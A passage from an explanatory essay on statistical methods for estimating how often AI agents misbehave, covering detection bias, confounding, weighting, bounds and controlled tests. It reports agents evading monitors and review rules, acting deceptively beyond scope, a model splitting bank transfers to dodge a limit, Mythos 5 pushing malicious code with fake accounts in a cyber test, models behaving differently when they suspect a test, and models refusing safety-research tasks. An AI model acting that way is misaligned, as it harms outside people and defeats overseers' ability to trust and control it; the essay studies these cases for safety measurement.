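A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the transcripts using detailed written instructions. The researchers tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked the cases the model rated severe, and compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labelled by hand. Whenever the judge rated a case severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued the agent's side as strongly as it could and then decided whether the rating should stand. The researchers reviewed disagreements between the two models and revised the instructions.

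These checks mainly guard against false alarms, which the researchers particularly wanted to avoid. They are much less useful for finding missed cases, because at a rate of 1.9%, 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of monitor evasion. The researchers also found it hard to catch lies by omission, because they would have had to search a whole transcript for something the agent should have mentioned.

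The effect of judging errors is easy to calculate:

> observed rate = (true rate × share of real cases caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of innocent sessions wrongly flagged)

Suppose the judge caught half of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.5% of innocent sessions. An observed rate of 1.9% would then imply a true rate of about 2.8%. If it caught every case but wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, the true rate would be about 0.9%. When misbehaviour is this rare, even a small false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate.

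The result also depends heavily on a few people's habits. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules for reviewing code. Agents can evade checks only in sessions that have them, so the rate across all sessions understates how often agents evade checks when they can. For the same reason, a company that introduces stricter review rules could see more violations from an unchanged agent. The researchers warn against using their data to compare models, since people gave different models different work.

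METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects individual cases instead of estimating how often they occur. It contained 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention, whether or not this caused harm. METR took 18 from its own tests of agents' capabilities and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. The 18 are only a selection; METR had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated.

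In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both went beyond what it should have done and acted deceptively. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not share.

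### Rising counts from better detection

Suppose a company's agents caused 100 harms last year and people noticed 50 of them. This year the company begins to audit its logs and finds 90% of harms. If the agents behave as before, the number of recorded incidents will rise from 50 to 90. Even if the agents improve and cause only 70 harms, the company will record 63, or 26% more than last year. A manager who saw only the totals might take permissions away from agents that had become safer.

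Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Of the 24 cases METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI. Anthropic may have published more cases in enough detail for METR to use, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often. If customers or regulators ranked companies by such counts, companies would have a reason to look less carefully for misbehavior or publish less about it.

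More public attention can raise a count too. Researchers who searched X for transcripts of conversations with AI systems found 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues a goal its user would not want. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9 times over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew 1.7 times. Relative to those posts, incidents grew about 2.9 times, an increase that general interest does not easily explain. Some of it could be a real change in behaviour, but more people may also have been using agents or sharing what those agents did.

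A company with good logs can separate these explanations better than an outsider can. It can run this year's detection method on last year's logs, so that both years get the same scrutiny. In the example, the new method would find about 90 harms in last year's logs and 63 in this year's, which would reveal the 30% improvement. This works only if the company kept last year's logs and they are as detailed as this year's. The company should also divide each year's count by the number of dangerous opportunities, in case the agents' work has changed.

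Any audit of logs will miss some harm. An agent may act somewhere that nobody records, and the damage may appear only after the session ends. The researchers who studied the 8,600 sessions could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered, because they did not have the full code. An agent that has learned to recognise signs of monitoring might also behave differently when it sees them.

Staff can measure part of this gap by adding known examples of misbehaviour to a copy of the logs and seeing how many the audit finds. If the audit finds 45 of 50, it catches about 90% of cases like those, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. It may do much worse on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to include.

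## Comparing permission levels when permissions were not given at random

A company with good logs can compare the incident rate in sessions where its agent had a wide permission with the rate in sessions where it did not. A lower rate with the permission does not by itself show that the permission is safe, because somebody decided which sessions got it, and the reasons for that decision may also affect how often things go wrong.

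This problem is well known in medicine. When doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, people who take it will die more often than people who don't, even if the drug is harmless. Epidemiologists call this bias confounding by indication. It arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome.

The heart drug digoxin is a well-documented case. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 52 studies of more than 620,000 patients. In the 28 studies with raw counts, 26.0% of the patients on digoxin died, compared with 18.8% of the others. But doctors were trained to give digoxin to sicker patients. Those who took it were on average more than two years older and more often diabetic, and their hearts pumped out a smaller share of the blood they held with each beat (33% against 42%).

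| Kind of analysis | Risk of death with digoxin, relative to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.76 | 1.57 to 1.97 |
| Adjusted for recorded differences | 1.61 | 1.31 to 1.97 |
| Propensity matched | 1.18 | 1.09 to 1.26 |
| Randomised trials | 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.05 |

Propensity matching compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't but whose records suggest they were about equally likely to get it. Matching removed most of the apparent harm, but only random assignment removed all of it. The trials enrolled only people with heart failure, so part of the difference could come from studying different patients. But propensity matching still gave a ratio of 1.18 among patients with heart failure or an irregular heartbeat. A more recent randomised trial, DECISION, also found no sign of harm. *Blinded withdrawal of randomized treatment with low-dose digoxin or placebo*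 reports that the rate of cardiovascular deaths and episodes of worsening heart failure was 0.81 times as high with digoxin (interval 0.61 to 1.07).

Statistical adjustment also leaves analysts a lot of freedom. Ziff and colleagues mention three analyses of the same dataset that came to different conclusions about whether digoxin was safe.

### Autonomy given to safe tasks

With agents, the bias is usually in the opposite direction. Operators tend to widen permissions first on the safest tasks, which can make a dangerous permission look safe. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, few groups of actions scored high for both risk and autonomy.

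Suppose a company has 10,000 low-hazard tasks and 10,000 high-hazard tasks. It lets its agent work autonomously on 80% of the low-hazard tasks and 20% of the high-hazard tasks, and a person supervises the rest.

| | Low-hazard tasks | High-hazard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With autonomy | 16 incidents in 8,000 (0.2%) | 80 in 2,000 (4%) | 96 in 10,000 (0.96%) |
| Under supervision | 2 incidents in 2,000 (0.1%) | 160 in 8,000 (2%) | 162 in 10,000 (1.62%) |

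Autonomy doubles the risk of an incident for both kinds of task, but the totals make it look as if autonomy cuts the risk by 41%.

Inverse probability weighting can correct this. Each task gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a task of its kind would get the permission level it actually got. An autonomous low-hazard task had an 80% chance of autonomy, so it counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 tasks. An autonomous high-hazard task had only a 20% chance, so it counts as 5. For supervised tasks, the weights are 5 for low hazard and 1.25 for high hazard. Each weighted group then represents all 20,000 tasks:

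> autonomy: (16 × 1.25 + 80 × 5) / 20,000 = 420 / 20,000 = 2.1%
>
> supervision: (2 × 5 + 160 × 1.25) / 20,000 = 210 / 20,000 = 1.05%

The weighted rates show the true doubling. With only two kinds of task, direct standardisation on an even mix would give the same answer. Weighting is more useful when tasks differ in many ways, such as the user's experience, the size of the project and whether the agent can reach live data. An analyst can then use a statistical model to estimate each task's probability of getting autonomy, without a separate group for every combination of these factors.

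But the analyst needs to know fairly accurately what drove the decision. Suppose the company's records put 20% of the tasks of each kind in the wrong hazard group. Weighting by the recorded group gives an estimated risk of about 1.26% for autonomy and 1.47% for supervision, so autonomy still looks safer. Even if only 10% of the labels are wrong, the estimated increase in risk from autonomy is about 19%, when it should be 100%.

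The bias can also make autonomy look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's sample, people were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones, and complex tasks may well be more dangerous. Estimates of autonomy's benefits have the same problem. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), but the busiest programmers may have been keener to try it.

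### Tasks that never get the permission

Now suppose the company never allows autonomy on high-hazard tasks. Its records still show 16 incidents in 8,000 autonomous low-hazard tasks, but the probability of autonomy for a high-hazard task is zero, so the weight for those tasks would be 1/0, which is undefined. Software that averages only the autonomous tasks in the records will report a risk of 0.2%. The risk under supervision is 1.05%, so autonomy seems to prevent four in five incidents.

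Weighting cannot fix this, because there are no autonomous high-hazard tasks to weight. The company has violated positivity, the requirement that every kind of task sometimes be done with the permission and sometimes without it.

The records can still put limits on the answer. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate the lowest and highest values consistent with the data when some outcomes are missing. Half of the company's tasks are low-hazard, with a risk of 0.2% under autonomy. The other half could have any risk from 0 to 100%. The overall risk if every task were autonomous is therefore between

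> 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 0% = 0.1%
>
> 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 100% = 50.1%

These Manski bounds are wide because the company knows very little about autonomy on its dangerous tasks. Narrowing them requires an added assumption. If autonomy never makes a high-hazard task safer, the risk under autonomy on those tasks is at least the 2% seen under supervision, and the lower bound rises to 1.1%. If autonomy multiplies the risk by at most four, the upper bound falls to 4.1%, but others could easily question why the limit is four rather than ten.

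Granting autonomy on just a few high-hazard tasks hardly helps. If the company does so for 10 of the 10,000, each one has a weight of 1,000. With a true risk of 4%, there is about a 66% chance that none of the ten has an incident, and the weighted estimate for autonomy is then 0.1%. A single incident would raise it to 5.1%, so the estimate can't be close to the true figure of 2.1%.

Permission systems often violate positivity by design. Anthropic's auto mode never checks edits inside a project, so its logs can't show whether checking them would prevent harm. At the other extreme, the classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside party. Approving some leaks to collect data would be a bad idea, but without any approvals, the logs can't be used to estimate how much harm such a permission would cause.

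*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) shows the correction and its limit in a simulation of AI research agents that choose which documents to open. Weighting by the probability of selection corrected the bias when an agent favoured certain documents. When the researchers made the choice deterministic, an agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, and they used an interval instead of a single estimate.

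### Imitating a randomised trial

Many errors in observational studies come from vague questions. To avoid these errors, researchers can use target trial emulation, in which they write a protocol for the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate it as closely as they can with existing records. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) lists seven things the protocol has to specify. The ticket company, for example, could use this method to study whether its agent should need approval before it changes the test copy of the database.

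| Part of the protocol | A possible version for the ticket company |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Tasks on the test copy that could have had either permission level, with hazard rated before work began |
| Strategies | The agent makes changes freely, or a person approves each change |
| Assignment | Random within each hazard rating, which the analyst imitates by weighting |
| Follow-up | From the agent's first action until a week after the task ends |
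| Outcome | Harmful changes, found by auditors who don't know which permission the agent had |
| Comparison | Risk under the permission level that each task started with |
| Analysis | A plan written before anyone sees the outcomes |

Comparing sessions by their starting permission matters because permissions can change during a session. In Claude Code, a session in auto mode goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. An analyst who sorted sessions by the mode they ended in would count some of the auto mode sessions with the most blocked actions as manual, which would make auto mode look safer.

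A comparison can also mislead if it starts follow-up too early. Suppose a company lets its agent work unsupervised on a project once it has completed 50 sessions there without an incident, and the agent then does 50 more, with a 1% risk in each. A comparison of "unsupervised projects" with others might include all 100 sessions, giving an expected incident rate of 0.5%. But the first 50 could not have contained an incident, because the project would not have qualified. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, after studies that counted the time patients had to survive before receiving a treatment as time on the treatment.

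Auditors need to check both groups for incidents equally thoroughly because supervision affects which incidents people notice. In the worked example, suppose supervisors notice every incident but people notice only half of those in autonomous work. The recorded weighted rate for autonomy then falls from 2.1% to 1.05%, the same as the rate under supervision, so the doubling no longer appears.

Supervision can vary a lot even among users in the category "a person approves each change." As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so some people who switch to it from manual approval get more checking of their agent's commands. Researchers who treated the switch as a loss of supervision would misinterpret the result.

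Companies already use this approach for other questions. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a toolkit that Netflix uses to estimate, for example, how playing one of its games affects whether members keep their subscriptions. The toolkit's diagnostics check whether the treated and untreated members are comparable. An analyst studying permissions could check whether, after weighting, the autonomous and supervised tasks had the same share of live databases, new users and large projects. Such checks cover only what somebody recorded. The Netflix paper also notes that observational estimates normally can't be compared with a known true answer, and it therefore emphasizes having people audit each step.

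### When the reason for the permission went unrecorded

An engineer may watch a task closely because the code looks fragile or a colleague mentioned a problem, and neither reason will be in the logs. Economists and epidemiologists have study designs for such cases, often called natural experiments, in which they look for something that changed who got a treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

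No published study appears to use these designs to estimate how an agent's permissions affect its incident rate, so the applications below are proposals. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest several of them but leave the data work to future research. They recommend collecting at least 500 incidents, including 75 from systems with little automation, to have a good chance of detecting a threefold difference in risk. They also want to know how many deployments the incidents came from. Public collections of incidents lack that information, which is one reason Kumar and colleagues' registry can't show whether autonomy causes harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compares the kinds of failure at low and high autonomy in a collection of 695 incidents, but draws no conclusions from the number of incidents at each level.

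**Changes in product defaults.** On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Auto mode stayed optional for a while on the Enterprise plan and for people who used Claude through other cloud providers, and users who had set their own default kept it. Anthropic could compare the change in incidents on the affected plans with the change elsewhere (a method called difference-in-differences). Suppose harmful sessions rose from 20 to 26 per 10,000 on the affected plans and from 15 to 17 per 10,000 on the Enterprise plan. The estimated effect of the new default would be 6 − 2 = 4 per 10,000. If the new default moved 40% of sessions into auto mode and had no other effect, the increase in those sessions would be 4/0.4 = 10 per 10,000.

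The main assumption is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the default had stayed the same. To check this, Anthropic would need several months of data from before the change, with each session's plan, starting mode and type of task, and audits that were equally thorough on every plan. The assumption could easily fail, because a week before the switch Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the classifier's computation, which could have changed how they used the product. Anthropic also planned to extend the default to the Enterprise plan within about a month, so there may have been little time to observe rare incidents. Another option would be to compare software versions, since Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions from version 2.1.283. But a new version can change many other things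 too, and the people who update first may be unusual.

The closest published research uses difference-in-differences to study software projects' adoption of AI tools, not the permission levels those tools are given. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with projects that adopted it later or never. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studied autonomous coding agents in a similar way, after matching each adopting project to up to three others that seemed about equally likely to adopt. Its models would rate a randomly chosen adopter as more likely to adopt than a randomly chosen other project 92% to 99% of the time. That suggests that few other projects closely resembled the adopters, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the matches.

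*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) illustrates how bias can remain after these adjustments. It divided 509 projects that had adopted AI coding tools by whether their code included saved instructions for the AI. Those with instructions were already more popular and active before adoption. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but the paper acknowledges that other good engineering habits could still explain some of the results. For example, a team that writes careful instructions for its agent probably also has better backups.

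If a company assigns approval requests to reviewers at random, comparing a lenient reviewer with a strict one is something like an experiment. Suppose each gets 10,000 requests. The lenient reviewer approves 9,900, and 60 of those actions cause harm. The strict reviewer approves 9,500, and 40 cause harm. The 400 extra approvals led to 20 more harmful actions, so about 5% of the actions that only the lenient reviewer would approve were harmful. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost 0 to about 10%.

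This calculation assumes that the strict reviewer would never approve a request the lenient one would refuse, and that the reviewers affect harm only through their approvals. The company would need to record who reviewed each request, how it chose the reviewer, and what happened afterwards. The design fails if difficult requests go to the strict reviewer or if employees wait until the lenient one is on duty. It could also fail if the strict reviewer gives the agent useful advice with each approval or is better at noticing harm.

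**Risk-score cut-offs.** Some systems require a person's approval only above a threshold. Suppose the ticket company's agent can refund up to $500 without asking. Refunds of $495 and $505 should be similar except that a person reviews the larger one, so comparing the rates of wrongful refunds just below and just above $500 would show the effect of review. Economists call this regression discontinuity. The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody can choose which side a case falls on. The company would need the exact amount of every requested refund, including those that reviewers refused, and a reliable way to find out which refunds were wrongful.

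An agent that splits a $600 refund into two payments of $300 would ruin the comparison. An unusually large number of refunds just below $500 would be a warning sign. Even a sound result would apply only to refunds of around $500, so a manager who wanted to let the agent refund $50,000 would learn almost nothing from it. A comparison around a risk-score cut-off has the same limitation, and the cases that most need evidence tend to be far above the cut-off.

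**Negative controls.** Another approach is to compare the groups on something the permission level can't affect. Permission to change files without approval, for example, can't affect whether a project's tests were already failing when the session began. Suppose that, after weighting, tests were failing at the start of 10% of autonomous sessions and 20% of supervised ones. The supervised projects must have been in worse shape to start with, so the analyst should not trust a lower incident rate under autonomy.

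A negative control is useful only if the same hidden causes affect both it and the real outcome. The company would need to record the state of each project before the agent's first action. Finding no difference between permission levels would be mildly reassuring, but hidden causes unrelated to failing tests could still bias the comparison. Incidents from the month before a permission was granted would be a poor control if the company granted the permission because that month had no incidents.

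### The unknown outcomes of blocked actions

When a reviewer blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) deals with it in a study of bail, where a judge can learn whether a defendant would commit another crime only by releasing them.

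A judge may have seen something that is not in the file, so released defendants who look similar on paper may not show what the jailed ones would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. They have an algorithm reject the riskiest of these until it is as strict as another judge, then compare how many of the remaining defendants reoffend with how many of those released by that judge do.

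The ticket company could test a new classifier in the same way. Of the lenient reviewer's 9,900 approved requests, the classifier would reject the 400 it rated most dangerous. That leaves 9,500, the same number that the strict reviewer approved. If fewer than 40 of these had caused harm, the classifier would have done better than the strict reviewer. This test also requires random assignment of requests. It can't show what would happen if the company became more permissive than its most lenient reviewer, which is often what a company needs to know when deciding whether to widen permissions.

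With software, a company can often also run a blocked command on a copy of the system to see what the command would have done. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar method for vehicles, in which researchers recorded simulated runs and replayed them with a safety monitor switched on. They warn that reconstructions depend on the model behind them. A test on a copied system likewise depends on what the copy includes. A copy without the links to other folders would have shown no damage from the agent that followed such links and deleted 48,000 files.

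If replay is impossible, Manski bounds still apply. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews the actions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Suppose one of the 9,993 actions that went ahead caused harm. Then allowing all 10,000 would have caused between 1 and 8 harms, if the other actions had stayed the same. That range is only 0.07 percentage points wide, but its highest value is eight times its lowest, so when harms are rare, even a few blocked actions can matter more than the rest of the log.

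Some of the agent's other actions would also have changed. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, which it would not have done if the reviewer had approved its original request.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. This is a sensible way to measure how often the reviewer blocks actions that users would allow. The sample leaves out requests that users refused, so it can't show whether the reviewer would catch those. It also can't show whether the approved actions turned out well. OpenAI used synthetic cases to test safety because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones.

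### How strong hidden bias would have to be

Analysts who can't rule out a hidden cause can at least calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. Suppose some characteristic of tasks is a times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of an incident by b. The largest factor by which it can distort the ratio between the groups' risks is

> (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

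In the worked example, high-hazard tasks were 4 times as common under supervision and 20 times as likely to have an incident. These differences could distort the ratio by a factor of at most 80/23, or about 3.5. They actually distorted it by a factor of about 3.4, lowering it from a true value of 2 to an apparent value of 0.59.

The E-value is the strength a hidden cause needs if a and b are equal. Setting both to E and the distortion to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives E² = RR × (2E − 1), and therefore

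> E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by it. If autonomy appears to halve the risk, RR is 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden characteristic could explain the whole effect if it were 3.41 times as common among supervised tasks and multiplied the risk of an incident by 3.41.

That might be a fairly strong result in medicine, where few unrecorded patient characteristics have such large effects, but it is weak for agents. A mistake on a live database can easily be dozens of times as likely to cause serious harm as the same mistake on a test copy. A characteristic that multiplies the risk by 20 needs to be only 2.1 times as common among the supervised tasks to explain an apparent halving of the risk.

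In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, the rate of serious harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. That gives a ratio of about 2.6 and an E-value of about 4.7, which may make the difference look more robust than it is. Anthropic counted harm as serious only if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, which a session without access to anything live can hardly do. If all the serious harm came from sessions with live access, such access would need to be only 2.6 times as common in the manual sessions to explain the whole difference. It could easily be that much more common if engineers switch to manual approval when they work on live infrastructure.

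Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids this problem because a person and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 800 that the person approved, while the person blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Differences between tasks can't explain that result, so it is much better evidence that the classifier blocks more dangerous commands than a typical user does. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents attempt such commands in real work.

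The E-value also covers only confounding, and the share of flagged sessions with serious harm could differ between modes because of false alarms. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 24 of which involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24 in each. If they also flagged 357 harmless manual sessions and 976 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares would be 24/381 (6.3%) for manual mode and 24/1,000 (2.4%) for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

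## Controlled tests and simulated deployments

A company that sets up tasks itself knows why some of them got a permission and others didn't. It can also create dangerous opportunities that rarely arise in ordinary use. In the running example, it would take 30,000 ordinary sessions to collect the 300 or so opportunities that could support a 1% bound on harmful attempts. Testers with a disposable copy of the database could stage 300 in a few days and record everything the agent tried, without endangering customers' orders.

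The drawback is that the testers choose the situations. If they write 300 variations on one trap, they may learn little more than they would from a handful. The failure rate also applies only to their mix of situations, not to the agent's future work. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) took errands such as ordering food and booking travel, and added attacks meant to make an agent break a safety rule. Across 750 such tasks, the attacks succeeded against seven agents between 25% and 60% of the time. These results are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't measure how often agents fail in real use.

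### The same model with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether a model that follows a rule in conversation still follows it when it can act. They simulated a bank that prohibited transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. They gave two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, five kinds of request: plain requests, and ones that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed administrative authority or described an emergency.

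Each model handled 50 requests of each kind under three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs. In one condition, the model had no tools. In the other two, it had tools in a bank that either allowed prohibited transfers or blocked them. The prompts and rules were the same throughout.

| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
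| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The text-only columns show how often a model gave advice that broke the rules, and the other columns show how often it attempted or completed a prohibited transfer. In one example, a model refused to move $2,000 because of the limit when it had no tools, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had them.

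Without tools, Llama had no violations in 250 requests, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on its violation rate. With tools, its average violation rate was 57%. The bound was correct for text responses but did not cover transfers. Giving a model permission to use tools can therefore change the chance of a harmful attempt, even if the model and the requests stay the same.

The size of this effect in other agents is much less clear, because both models are old and the experiment covers one simple banking task. Yu and colleagues designed most of the requests to pressure the models to break the rule, and they expect lower violation rates in routine use. That pressure can't explain Llama's 63% violation rate on plain requests, but a newer model might do far better on those.

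The paper also reports that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic runs and completed them in 41%, and it interprets the gap as misbehaviour that guardrails concealed. The gap may just reflect the design, because half of the 100 runs had blocking. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs in each half, there would be 82 attempts and 41 completed transfers.

### A cyber test with safeguards switched off

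The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers left internet access open and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do.

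In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

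Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. An exact 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they were not entirely independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs may therefore reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to go beyond the task.

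The conditions also made such behaviour more likely. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve without exceeding the agent's scope, and the agents had no instructions to leave outsiders alone. But agents sometimes did the same thing when their instructions were workable. The 21% shows what one model would try without the usual protections, but it is a poor estimate of what ordinary customers would see, since they use models with the filters on and mostly give them easier work.

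Other tests produced very different rates. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up later. These results don't conflict with UK AISI's, because the models, tasks and methods of detection all differed, but they show that a failure rate means little without a description of the test.

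Removing safeguards can also make a test dangerous for people outside it. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most testing about two months later with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Asking an agent and watching it act

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. Agents periodically replace their history with a summary during long tasks. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50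 turns. Another system generated realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (95% interval about 3% to 31%). The explicit prohibition therefore greatly reduced attacks, but the researchers detected no such reduction from facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion.

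Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

A company that asks its agent what it would do with a live database could easily get reassuring answers even if the agent would behave badly. In the replays, models often attacked without explicitly considering harm to real people or systems. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any such reasoning. When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, it often concluded on weak grounds that the person was simulated. One of these grounds was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI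 coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better because it thinks somebody is checking. Both seem to have happened in these replays. Mythos 5 justified continuing by its belief that the target was simulated. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of the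 test.

Most tests are easy for AI models to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real use and in six groups of standard tests, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each test group as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

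This measures how recognisable the tests are to a model that has been asked to look, not whether GPT-5.2 noticed while doing the task. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in its written reasoning in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming and 1.2% of runs on tests for gaming a task's scoring. In real use, the figure was 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

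Newer models are more suspicious that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic looked for this suspicion in models' internal states as well as in their text. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. The score passed the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

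These figures come from Anthropic's report on the model, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In that post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This makes a good result hard to interpret. Suppose an audit of 1,000 runs finds 6 harmful attempts, all of them among the 570 runs in which suspicion played no part. Some or all of the other 430 runs may have been clean only because the model was suspicious, so the number of harmful attempts without suspicion could be anything from 6 to 436.

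Dropping the 430 suspicious runs wouldn't solve the problem, because a model is probably most suspicious in the most dangerous situations. A better approach would be to run the same situations with and without the clues that reveal the test, assigning the clues at random, and compare the results.

Harmful behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even if the model says that it is in a simulation. The detector's results support this. An agent that mistook even 5% of real sessions for tests would do so 500 times in 10,000 sessions. If it took less care when it suspected a test, it would then be careless with real systems, as Mythos 5 was in July.

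In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. But two of the models frequently refused some of the work, and an agent that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. A clean test result, like a clean deployment record, should therefore come with a count of the tasks the agent attempted in which it could have misbehaved.

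### Replaying real conversations with a new model

One way to make a test less recognisable is to build it from real use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed a method called deployment simulation for estimating how often a new model will misbehave before its release. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove details that identify users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
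2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
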